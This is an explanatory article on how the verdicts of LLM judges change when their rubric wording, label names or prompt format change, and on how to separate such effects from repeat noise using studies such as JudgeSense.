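# Sensitivity of LLM judge verdicts to rubric wording, label names and prompt format

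## What is an LLM judge, and which parts of its prompt can vary?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to grade, compare or classify text, usually text written by another language model. It receives the text with a written prompt and returns a verdict, which can be a label, a score or a choice between two texts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to grade chatbots on open-ended questions, which have no answer key and are slow and expensive for humans to grade. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, found that a judge with a single rubric (the written criteria for the verdict) in several cases matched or beat non-expert human graders while using less than a thousandth of the time and money.

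Judges mostly score a single text, choose the better of two, or sort texts into categories such as safe and unsafe. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that pairwise comparison becomes unwieldy as the number of chatbots grows (10 chatbots make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950), while scores for single answers are more likely to shift when the judge model is replaced. Pairwise judging also requires a second text, which often doesn't exist outside chatbot contests.

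### Where the verdicts go

Many benchmark results are now sums of judge verdicts. For HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a judge takes the criteria one at a time and returns 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. The points give a score for each conversation, and the overall score is the average over conversations.

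Other judges work as filters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that classify text according to a written policy, the safety field's usual word for a rubric. OpenAI uses an internal tool of the same design to block unsafe images and videos as its generators produce them. In some launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. Developers also use judges to filter training data, according to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

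Judges also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that pushes a model towards outputs with high scores. In *RubricArmor* (2026), a judge returns PASS or FAIL on each criterion of a rubric, and the reward is the fraction passed. With five criteria, one changed verdict moves the reward by 0.2. *Rubricon* (2026) used the same judge to compute rubric rewards during training and to score the trained model on 500 unseen HealthBench prompts. If that judge's verdicts depend on an incidental detail of its prompt, that detail affects both the training and the test scores.

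### The parts of a judge prompt

In the following invented example, the judge has to accept or reject a chatbot's answer to a question about mixing two medicines. The right-hand column contains everything the judge receives, in order.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Role | You are a reviewer of health information. |
| Instruction | Read the chatbot's answer and decide whether it meets the rubric. |
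| Rubric | The answer must not expose the user to any risk of harm. |
| Verdict labels | If the answer meets the rubric, the verdict is ACCEPTABLE. If it does not, the verdict is UNACCEPTABLE. |
| Answer format | Reply with the verdict only. |
| Text to be judged | "You can take ibuprofen now and then while you are on low-dose aspirin. If you need it every day, ask your pharmacist first." |

The first five rows make up the judge prompt. The last row stays fixed. The chatbot's answer is a borderline item. Its advice is moderate, but taking the two drugs together carries some risk of stomach bleeding, and informed people could disagree about whether "any risk" rules the answer out.

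Prompts in actual use add detail to this basic structure. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four sections: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what violates the policy and what does not, and four to six short borderline examples. Much of the rest is up to the prompt's author. The guide uses 0 and 1 as verdict labels in one template and VALID and INVALID in another, and the answer can be a single character or a small data record with a rule number and a rationale. Advice also differs on where the reasoning goes. OpenAI suggests that the model decide first and then justify briefly, whereas the sample scoring prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts step-by-step analysis before a score from 1 to 10. The textbook's two sample prompts also use different criteria. The one for single answers lists helpfulness, accuracy and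 clarity, and the one for pairs replaces clarity with depth of explanation, with no indication that this was meant as a change of standard.

Each part of the example can change while the text and, on the face of it, the question remain the same.

| Kind of change | What the new prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Reworded criterion | "The answer may not put the user at any risk of harm." |
| Renamed labels | "If the answer meets the rubric, the verdict is Category 1. If it does not, the verdict is Category 2." |
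| Reordered instructions | The labels and the answer format come first, the rubric last. |
| Score scale | "Rate how well the answer meets the rubric, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully)." |
| JSON answer | "Reply with {"verdict": "ACCEPTABLE"} or {"verdict": "UNACCEPTABLE"}." |

(JSON is a plain-text format that other software can parse.) A good judge should reach the same decision on the aspirin answer under all of these. The score scale complicates this, because a 3 is neither ACCEPTABLE nor UNACCEPTABLE until someone picks a cut-off, and that choice is a decision about the standard.

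### Equivalent rewrites and changed standards

Adding the word "serious" to the rubric, so that it reads "The answer must not expose the user to any *serious* risk of harm", changes the standard. The aspirin answer might well fail under "any risk" and pass under "serious risk", and a judge that returned UNACCEPTABLE both times could be at fault for ignoring the change. An equivalent rewrite keeps the standard the same, so a flip (a different verdict on the same text) counts against the judge.

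The distinction is clear at the extremes and hard to apply in between. The most careful attempt comes from Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, who studied judges that label the conduct of AI agents as safe or unsafe. Their annotators checked each rewritten policy against the original on six points:

- how strong the duty is (must, should or may)
- which behaviour it covers
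- which exceptions apply
- who has to justify the conduct
- which verdict holds when the facts are uncertain
- how severe a risk has to be before it counts

A rewrite passed as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points on the checklist unchanged. Of the rewrites the team intended as equivalent, 97% passed at the first attempt. But the annotators also found nothing changed in 30% of the rewrites the team had designed to shift the standard, either because they missed the change or because they did not think it counted as one.

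Some of the pairs classed as "equivalent" also look debatable. Weng and colleagues illustrate a synonym swap by changing a rule that an agent "must not share private information without verified authorization" to one that it "is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent". But information can be private without being confidential, and authorization can come from someone other than the person whose consent is at issue.

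Changing the order of a policy can cause subtler problems. "The answer is acceptable only if it exposes the user to no risk" and "the answer is unacceptable only if it exposes the user to some risk" logically draw the same line. But if the judge cannot tell whether a risk exists, the first wording favours rejecting the answer and the second favours accepting it. Weng and colleagues therefore do not treat a policy as equivalent if it is rewritten to begin with safe conduct instead of unsafe conduct. They do treat it as equivalent if an exception is moved to the front, reasoning that a judge should apply the whole policy whatever its order.

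Even in very short prompts, two wordings of the same instruction may differ in meaning. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) uses a benchmark of 880 items, each with two wordings of the same instruction. One wording is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Its partner is "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." An automatic check confirmed that both wordings in every pair allow the same answers and that YES means the same thing in each. This check matters because one template in an earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, reversed the meaning of the answers and so inflated the disagreement for every judge. But no such check can establish that "accurate" and "factually correct" set the same standard. A statement with a rounded figure might meet one and not the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that equivalence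 remains an assumption of their design, and the same holds, to varying degrees, for every study of rewording.

### What average agreement can hide

People normally validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4, their strongest judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also tells developers to calibrate model-based graders against human experts, and warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments.

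Calibration of this kind is necessary, but as Bellibatlu and colleagues note, a judge can track human opinion well on average and still flip its verdicts on individual items. For example, a judge with two labels might match the human verdict on 80 of 100 chatbot answers, both before and after the rubric is reworded. Its verdicts may be identical under both wordings. Or it may have corrected all 20 of its errors and made 20 new ones, in which case 40 of the 100 verdicts flipped while the agreement rate stayed the same. In general, if agreement is *a* under both wordings, the share of verdicts that flip can be anywhere from zero to 2(1 − *a*), for any *a* of at least one half.

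Verdict flips that cancel out may do little harm to a benchmark average. But when a judge is used as a filter, each flip releases or blocks a particular text, and in training, each flip changes the reward for a particular answer. Some flips would have happened without any change in wording, because a judge can give different verdicts when the identical prompt runs twice. Researchers have to subtract this repeat noise before they attribute flips to the wording.

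### Earlier findings on ordinary tasks

The suspicion that wording matters comes from studies in 2023 and 2024 of models doing ordinary tasks, such as answering questions or classifying passages. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts (separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style). Across 53 tasks, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, instead paraphrased the instructions for 20 models on 39 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46%. For 15 of the 25 tasks in their main analysis,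 they found two valid paraphrases that produced largely opposite rankings of the models. But Hua and others, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, argue that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which marks a right answer wrong if its form is unexpected, and that the variation shrinks when an LLM judge does the marking.

That last argument makes the judge's own stability more important, because any sensitivity the judge has is now part of the benchmark. Older measurements don't show how large that sensitivity is, since they were made on models that perform tasks and don't carry over to judges. The main reason, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues, is that a judge picks one of a few fixed answers instead of composing its own, so what matters is whether its decision stays the same. Having few possible answers could make a judge steadier, because a slight shift in the model's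 leaning changes the verdict only if it crosses the line between two labels. But on a borderline item, a slight shift could reverse the verdict.

The outputs differ somewhat less than this suggests, since the 53 tasks of Sclar and colleagues were also multiple-choice and classification tasks with a short list of valid answers. Weng and colleagues stress another difference that seems to hold up better, which is that a judge's rubric defines the right verdict, whereas the right answer to an ordinary task doesn't depend on the prompt. A country's capital, for example, is the same however one asks for it. Rewording a rubric may therefore disrupt how the judge applies the standard, change the standard itself, or do both. Accuracy figures for ordinary tasks cannot separate these effects. They also come from models that are now several generations old, and they record how many answers were right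 under each prompt, not which answers changed.

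## How is an effect of wording told apart from chance?

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, a developer rewords the rubric, and 15 verdicts change. Some of those verdicts might have changed anyway if the original prompt had been run again. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses two terms from psychological testing to separate this noise from the effect of wording. Test-retest reliability is consistency when the same prompt is run again, and parallel-forms reliability is consistency across prompts that ask the same thing in different words. A study of wording has to measure both, because only the difference between them can be due to the wording.

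### Repeat noise and temperature

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then picks one in a way that depends on the temperature setting. At temperature 1, the model draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a judge that gives ACCEPTABLE 70% and UNACCEPTABLE 30% returns UNACCEPTABLE in about three runs out of ten. Lower temperatures favour the more likely token more strongly, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

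A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt even at temperature 0, where its output should in principle be identical every time. The probabilities shift slightly between runs because computers round the numbers they calculate with and providers process requests in batches that vary in make-up. When two labels are almost tied, a rounding difference can change the verdict. Providers also sometimes update a model without notice. If that happens between the runs with the old wording and the runs with the new one, the update will look like an effect of wording.

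Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured repeat noise with unusually many runs. The study used 29 questions, each with two answers of similar quality, and asked two small OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini) 50 times per question which answer was better. The temperature was 1, the default. A question's flip rate was the share of the 50 runs that departed from the most common verdict:

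flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict ÷ all runs)

The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few questions were near it. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge gave the same verdict in every run on more than a quarter of the questions. Each had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict, a tie, came up in only 22 of 50 runs.

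The 13.6% includes some flips caused by answer order as well as repeat noise, because Yagubyan shuffled which answer came first. However, counting departures from the majority understates how often two single runs disagree. A judge that splits 80 to 20 departs from its majority in 20% of runs, but two of its runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The same formula, applied to Yagubyan's flip rates for each question, gives about 18% disagreement between two runs of GPT-4o-mini, whose mean flip rate was 13.3%. The 18% is the right baseline for a flip rate between two wordings, which normally compares one run with another.

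At temperature 0, with ten runs per question, mean flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, although one question still reached 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching. If these runs also shuffled the answers, answer order may account for some of the flips.

Other measurements at temperature 0 mostly show little noise. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 judges five times with each of three prompts, and agreement between runs was always at least 95.5%. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 94% of the scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 were identical across three runs. But a judge's consistency can vary greatly between tasks. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the most consistent judge that *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested returned the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3%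 of cases.

Repeat noise also depends heavily on settings the developer chooses. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 11 judges score essays at temperature 0.7 and again at temperature 0. The choice of 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. A noise figure from another study, or from the same judge at another temperature, is therefore a poor substitute for a new measurement. A new measurement can still be misleading if the provider answers repeated requests from a cache, which makes any judge look perfectly consistent. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) turned off caching before repeating their runs.

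### Judging each item four times

Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but doesn't show how much is left. Yagubyan also tried two prompts on ten questions, 20 runs each, and compared the majority verdicts. The majority changed in 5 of 20 cases. On a question where a judge splits 54 to 46, however, two batches of 20 runs under the *same* prompt will often have different majorities too. The study has no second batch under the same prompt, so it is unclear how many of the five changes came from the prompt. (One of the two prompts also told the judge to think step by step, which goes beyond rewording.)

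The benchmark JudgeSense, by Bellibatlu and colleagues, has the missing comparison built in. Each item goes to the judge four times, with the text to be judged unchanged:

1. wording A
2. wording A again
3. wording B
4. wording B again

If the verdicts are YES, YES, NO, NO, the judge agrees with itself under each wording and disagrees between them, which points to the wording. If they are YES, NO, NO, YES, the judge is just noisy on this item, even though a comparison of the first run under each wording would have recorded a flip. One item proves little either way, so the benchmark computes two rates over all items in a task:

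agreement across wordings = share of items with the same verdict under A and B

agreement with itself = share of items with the same verdict when the identical prompt runs twice, averaged over A and B

The result is the difference between them. Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first, so their figures are usually negative. Turned round, the difference is the cost of rewording:

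cost of rewording = agreement with itself − agreement across wordings

This equals the excess flip rate (the flip rate under a rewrite minus the repeat noise), because each flip rate is 1 minus the corresponding agreement.

Weng and colleagues use the excess flip rate for safety judges, with a slightly different baseline. They run the original policy three times at temperature 0 and count how many of the three pairs of runs disagree, but they run each rewritten policy only once. This measures the judge's noise under the original policy but not under the rewrites, which can matter a good deal, as the arithmetic below shows.

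### Why a noisy judge can look insensitive

On the coherence task in JudgeSense, judges rate 250 summaries from 1 to 5. Two of them compare as follows.

| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Agreement with itself | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.792 | 0.998 | 0.206 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.616 | 0.670 | 0.054 |

Claude Haiku almost never changes a summary's score when given the identical prompt again, but it changes about 21% of its scores when the prompt is reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash changes 38% of its scores under rewording and 33% when the prompt is unchanged. In the last column, the effect of rewording is therefore almost four times as large for Claude Haiku. Choosing a judge by that column alone would favor DeepSeek, even though its scores are much less repeatable.

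The subtraction causes this. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the judge returns verdict *k* under wording A, and *q*ₖ the same probability under wording B. If the runs are independent, two runs under A agree with probability Σ*p*ₖ², two runs under B with probability Σ*q*ₖ², and one run under each with probability Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ. For a single item, the expected cost is then

½Σ*p*ₖ² + ½Σ*q*ₖ² − Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ = ½Σ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

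Subtracting the disagreement rate between repeated runs from the rate between runs under different wordings gives the square of the change in the probability of a YES, and squaring makes any partial shift look smaller. If a rewording takes a judge from always YES to always NO, the difference on that item is 1, the maximum. If it takes a noisy judge from 70% YES to 30% YES, runs under different wordings disagree 58% of the time and repeated runs 42% of the time, so the difference is only 0.16, although the probability of a YES has fallen by 40 percentage points.

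The formula also shows why finding a cost "significantly different from zero" means little. The expected cost is above zero whenever the two wordings produce even slightly different probabilities, so with enough data almost any rewording would pass such a test. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore test whether the cost exceeds 0.02, or 2 percentage points, which they regard as the smallest difference of practical interest. They chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results, whereas Weng and colleagues preregistered a threshold of 5 percentage points.

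The two studies' figures are not interchangeable, however. If a judge always labels a text SAFE under the original policy but does so in only 80% of runs under the rewrite, the method of Weng and colleagues gives an excess flip rate of 0.20, because a fifth of the verdicts flip and there is no noise under the original to subtract. The JudgeSense method gives 0.04, because it also accounts for how often the judge disagrees with itself under the rewrite. Both methods are reasonable, but they measure slightly different things. The method of Weng and colleagues is probably the better choice for a developer who wants to know how many verdicts will change.

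To limit the distortion, Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions from any result (one judge on one task) in which the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. They adopted this rule after a pilot run in which a wrongly set parameter made the judge so noisy that the effect of wording disappeared entirely. Nothing in the output distinguished this from a judge that wording really did not affect. Eleven of the 98 results fall below 90%, six of them on coherence, including the one for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

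Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this rule for the Qwen 3 family. The two smaller judges fall below the 0.90 bar more often than the largest, so their sensitivity can be measured less often. The pooled averages therefore describe the steadier judges and give little information about how wording affects the judges that may most need checking. Even above 0.90, an effect of wording is harder to detect in a judge that just clears the bar than in one that never disagrees with itself.

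A second run of Claude Haiku shows the same distortion within a single judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent it the same items in batches of fifty through an agent harness, which is software that wraps a model for longer tasks. The harness gave no control over temperature. On coherence, agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560 and agreement with itself from 0.998 to 0.684. The gap between the two rates, which measures the effect of rewording, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the judge had become less reliable in both respects. The gap is hard to interpret on its own, so a report of it should include both agreement rates, measured in the setting where the judge will be used.

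### Judges that nearly always say YES

Subtracting repeat noise does not correct for a judge that gives almost every item the same verdict. If a judge answers YES to every item under any wording, its verdicts match perfectly across wordings, so the measured effect of rewording is zero.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement between two sets of verdicts, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that would arise by chance if each set kept its own proportions of YES and NO but the two were otherwise unrelated:

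κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the following invented example, a judge evaluates 100 statements under two wordings.

| | Wording B: YES | Wording B: NO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A: YES | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Wording A: NO | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The verdicts match on 92 statements, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. But with 94% YES under both wordings, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. It is low because only two of the six statements that received a NO under wording A also received one under wording B. If the judge had instead returned YES for half of the statements under each wording and the verdicts still matched on 92, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.84. If the judge returns YES for every statement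 under both wordings, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 1 and kappa is undefined.

The same correction applies when researchers compare a judge with humans. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, matched the human choice 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Chance probably doesn't explain all of this gap, because 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70 when two labels are used equally often. The raw figure excludes comparisons that humans called a tie, so if kappa includes them, the two numbers describe different sets of items.

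A judge can have a high kappa between repeated runs and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly consistent from run to run but clearly favoured answers in one position. When Qwen 3 8B judged each pair in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time, instead of the 50% expected without position bias.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the spread of each judge's verdicts by their entropy, which is 0 bits if every verdict is the same and 1 bit if two labels are equally common. The invented judge above would score about 0.33 bits. The lowest value in JudgeSense was 0.88, so favouring one label does not explain the stability of any of its 25 judges.

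### Checking that both wordings ask the same question

Repeated runs cannot show whether two wordings set the same standard. If the standards differ, a judge that follows both wordings correctly will change its verdicts between them, and repeated runs under each wording will still give identical verdicts.

JudgeSense has five wordings for each of its four tasks, which makes ten pairs per task and forty in all. For each pair, the benchmark's automatic check compares the allowed answers and their meaning, and confirms that both wordings name the right criterion (a coherence prompt has to ask about coherence) and are not near-copies. Nobody has had people rate whether the two wordings in each pair set the same standard, as Weng and colleagues did for their safety policies. This would be a small job because the judged text is identical under both wordings, so annotators could compare forty pairs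 of short instructions without reading the 880 items.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some runs produce no verdict. The judge may decline to answer, or it may write a sentence instead of the required single letter. How researchers count these cases can change the result considerably.

Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable answer as a disagreement, because the judge completed its answer but failed to follow the format. They exclude refusals and report them separately, reasoning that a judge that refuses has not made two conflicting judgments. If a refusal counted as a third label, a judge that refused everything would look perfectly stable.

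Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both problems on the relevance task, which uses medical texts about COVID-19. Of 1,000 calls, 583 produced a verdict, 249 a refusal and 168 an unreadable answer. A program that counted refusals as unreadable answers would report that 41.7% of answers broke the format. The correct figure is 22.4%, or 168 of the 751 calls that the judge did not refuse. The rate of unreadable answers was 33% under one wording and 12% under the other. Some of the relevance prompts did not require a one-letter answer, so much of the apparent disagreement between wordings was probably a difference in format.

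Removing refusals can bias the result, because a rewording can change whether the judge answers at all, and the items that remain may be the easy ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also calculated the lowest and highest agreement across wordings that Claude Sonnet could have had, depending on how it would have judged the refused items. The range is 0.486 to 0.746, which is too wide to be of much use, but a single figure would have suggested more precision than the data support.

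Weng and colleagues retried unreadable answers up to twice and then analyzed only the readable ones, which left 245 of 300 items for Gemini 3 Flash. If the judge tended to break the format on difficult items, excluding them would make it look steadier than it is.

### How much independent evidence is there?

Four verdicts on one summary are not independent, because if the summary is a borderline item, all four are likely to be unstable together. Both JudgeSense and the study by Weng and colleagues therefore compute their confidence intervals (ranges that express how far chance could have moved a result) by item. They draw a random sample of items with replacement, keep all the verdicts on each item together, recompute the result, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the interval. Drawing single verdicts instead would make the interval too narrow.

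Items can also depend on one another. The 250 relevance items in JudgeSense come from only 50 search topics, and the 250 summaries come from 92 articles. When Bellibatlu and colleagues resampled topics and articles instead of items, the intervals hardly changed.

Dependence between judges is a bigger problem. Models from the same vendor share training data and methods, so three sizes of Qwen 3 with the same weakness are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Bellibatlu and colleagues group the judges by vendor, which makes the standard errors of the averages 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. The evidence that the average loss from rewording exceeds 0.02 is strong enough on all four tasks if every judge counts as independent, but on only two if judges are grouped by vendor. Even that result rests on six to eight vendors per task, none of them OpenAI.

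An intermediate version of the study, done without such grouping, included the claim that the task matters more than the choice of judge. It was based on only three judges, all from Anthropic, which behaved alike because they were related. With 25 judges, differences between judges were about as large as differences between tasks, and the claim was withdrawn.

### The withdrawn first version of JudgeSense

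The first version of JudgeSense had more basic defects, and its authors withdrew it after review. They had described its 75 items as taken from existing benchmarks but had written them directly into the program code. In every comparison of two texts, the correct one came first, so a judge that always answered A could not be told apart from a perfect judge.

The third defect was the reversed template mentioned earlier. It asked whether a response contained factual errors, so NO meant the response was accurate, whereas in the other templates YES meant accurate. A judge that understood both questions had to give opposite answers, which the benchmark recorded as a flip. Almost every judge had nearly the same flip rate, which pointed to the defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues now describe a rate that does not vary with the model as a property of the instrument. In the first version, GPT-4o-mini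 checked the pairs of wordings for equivalence, but it passed pairs with the reversed template, which is a good reason not to rely on a single model for certification.

Rebuilding the benchmark introduced new errors. At one stage, the program cycled through the pairs of wordings in step with its alternation between true and false statements, so the pair revealed the right answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues found this and other faults by asking what score a method with no understanding would get. In the current version, the judge sees each pair of texts in both orders, so always answering A scores exactly 50%.

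Older copies of the paper online still show the withdrawn results, including perfect stability on the two tasks that compare texts and a flip rate of about 37% on factual accuracy. Those copies list nine judges. The current PDF has 25 judges and 880 items, and its figures supersede the older ones.

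## How often does rewording the same question change the verdict?

On all four JudgeSense tasks, judges flip more verdicts under a new wording than they do when the identical prompt runs again. The difference is large for ratings of coherence and much smaller for the other tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items from collections that people had already labelled, with these results:

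| Task | What the judge decides | Items | Average cost of rewording | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 250 | 0.181 | 0.062 to 0.332 |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | 250 | 0.057 | 0.012 to 0.140 |
| Preference | Which of two chatbot answers is better | 130 | 0.045 | 0.000 to 0.131 |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | 250 | 0.034 | −0.008 to 0.114 |

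A value of 0.181 means about 18 extra flips per 100 summaries. The one negative value belongs to a judge whose verdicts matched slightly more often across wordings than across repeat runs of the same wording, which can happen by chance. The table leaves out the eleven results below the 90% self-agreement threshold. Including them lowers the coherence figure to 0.158 and changes the others by at most half a percentage point.

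These figures come from slight changes in wording. For example, one coherence prompt reads "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)" and another reads "Score this text's coherence: 1 (incoherent) through 5 (very coherent)", and both then ask for the number only. All five coherence wordings name the same quality and the same endpoints, so differences in the standard they set are unlikely to explain the largest effect in the benchmark. This is less certain for the preference prompts, since one asks which response is "better" and another asks which is "of higher quality".

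Part of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from the answer scale. A judge that rates from 1 to 5 can change its answer in more ways than one that answers YES or NO, and most of the changed ratings moved by a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as high and 1 to 3 as low, the figure for coherence fell to 0.074, which is still the largest of the four but only about 1.3 times the figure for factuality. When a task has only two possible answers, a judge's assessment can also shift without changing its answer, so the low figures for relevance and preference don't necessarily show that judges are steady.

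Coherence is also the task on which judges agree least with people. The best of the 25 judges matched the human annotators' rounded average rating for 45% of the summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched it for 35%. Many summaries probably have no clearly correct rating, and a small change in the prompt can move a judge's rating of those between 3 and 4.

After grouping the judges by vendor, Bellibatlu and colleagues found strong enough evidence that the effect of rewording exceeds their threshold of 0.02 for coherence and factuality. The evidence fell just short for preference and well short for relevance. The wording of relevance prompts may still matter, because 13 of the 24 relevance results are too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one measured. With a threshold of 0.05, the evidence would have been strong enough only for coherence.

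### Differences between judges

The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of task. On coherence, the effect of rewording is 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. That gap of 0.270 is wider than the 0.146 gap between the best and worst tasks for a typical judge.

Repeat noise lowers the measured effect of rewording, so the judge with the smallest effect doesn't always have the fewest flips. Gemini 3.7 Flash changed 16% of its coherence ratings under a new wording, while Mistral Medium changed 11% despite a larger measured effect (0.086).

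The same distinction matters for the finding that model size does not predict stability. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table shows each model's agreement across wordings, then the effect of rewording where the model's verdicts were consistent enough to interpret it.

| Task | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
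|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.852 (cost 0.060) | 0.888 (cost 0.042) | 0.952 (cost 0.044) |
| Coherence | 0.560 | 0.576 | 0.704 (cost 0.272) |
| Preference | 0.769 | 0.869 (cost 0.050) | 0.954 (cost 0.027) |
| Relevance | 0.870 (cost 0.032) | 0.932 (cost 0.004) | 0.952 (cost 0.036) |

The number of extra flips that rewording causes follows no consistent order by model size, and on relevance the middle model has by far the fewest. Agreement across wordings, however, rises with size on every task. On preference, the smallest model changed 23% of its verdicts and the largest 5%, though some of the 23% are format failures, since 11% of the smallest model's answers on this task were unreadable. The finding therefore holds for the extra flips but not for the total number of flips, which is what most users of a judge would notice. Three models from one family are also too few to establish a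 rule.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran inside an agent harness, the measured effect of rewording fell on the other tasks, as it had on coherence. It fell from 0.044 to 0.010 on factuality, from 0.058 to 0.029 on relevance and from 0.081 to 0.012 on preference. These drops are misleading because rewording flipped more verdicts in the harness than through the direct connection on all three tasks (10% instead of 4% on factuality), but repeat noise grew even faster.

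The harness seems to add more noise to some tasks than to others. Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran later versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus in it, and these gave consistent verdicts on 97% to 99% of factuality items but only 62% to 85% of coherence items. Perhaps the harness mainly changes verdicts that were already close to a boundary, but three models from one vendor are too few to establish that.

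The 25 judges include no OpenAI model and few of the largest models from any vendor, and all the prompts are in English. The instructions are only a sentence or two long, whereas many judges in practice use a detailed rubric.

### Other studies of paraphrased prompts

Yagubyan did test two OpenAI judges, but only on ten questions, which both judges saw. The five changed majorities mentioned earlier, two from GPT-4o-mini and three from GPT-4.1-mini, are therefore 25% of 20 cases. Even if those cases were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 47%. They are not independent, because the judges shared the same questions. One of the two prompts also added step-by-step instructions, so the 25% is even weaker evidence of how often an equivalent rewrite changes a majority verdict.

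There is more evidence from search, where developers use LLM judges to decide whether a passage is relevant to a query. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked 15 researchers and 15 language models to write judge prompts from the same guidelines. Each wrote one prompt for yes-or-no judgments, one for a scale from 0 to 3, and one for choosing between two passages. Arabzadeh and Clarke discarded the unusable prompts, ran the remaining 72 on three judges (GPT-4o and two small open models), and compared the verdicts with those of professional assessors.

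With GPT-4o choosing between passages, the prompts written by language models all led to about 85% agreement with the assessors. The prompts written by people averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. That is roughly the spread one would see if a third of the prompts scored near zero and the rest near 85%. Scores near zero are possible because Arabzadeh and Clarke showed each pair in both orders and counted an agreement only if the judge preferred the right passage both times. A prompt under which the judge always picked the first passage would therefore score zero. The result shows that a reasonable-looking prompt can fail badly, but it doesn't measure the effect of swapping in a synonym, because nobody checked that the 72 prompts set the same standard.

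The variances that Arabzadeh and Clarke report do not support their description of the 0-to-3 judgments as the most sensitive to the prompt. With prompts written by people, the variance is smallest on the 0-to-3 scale for all three judges, partly because the two small models barely agreed with the assessors on that scale under any prompt.

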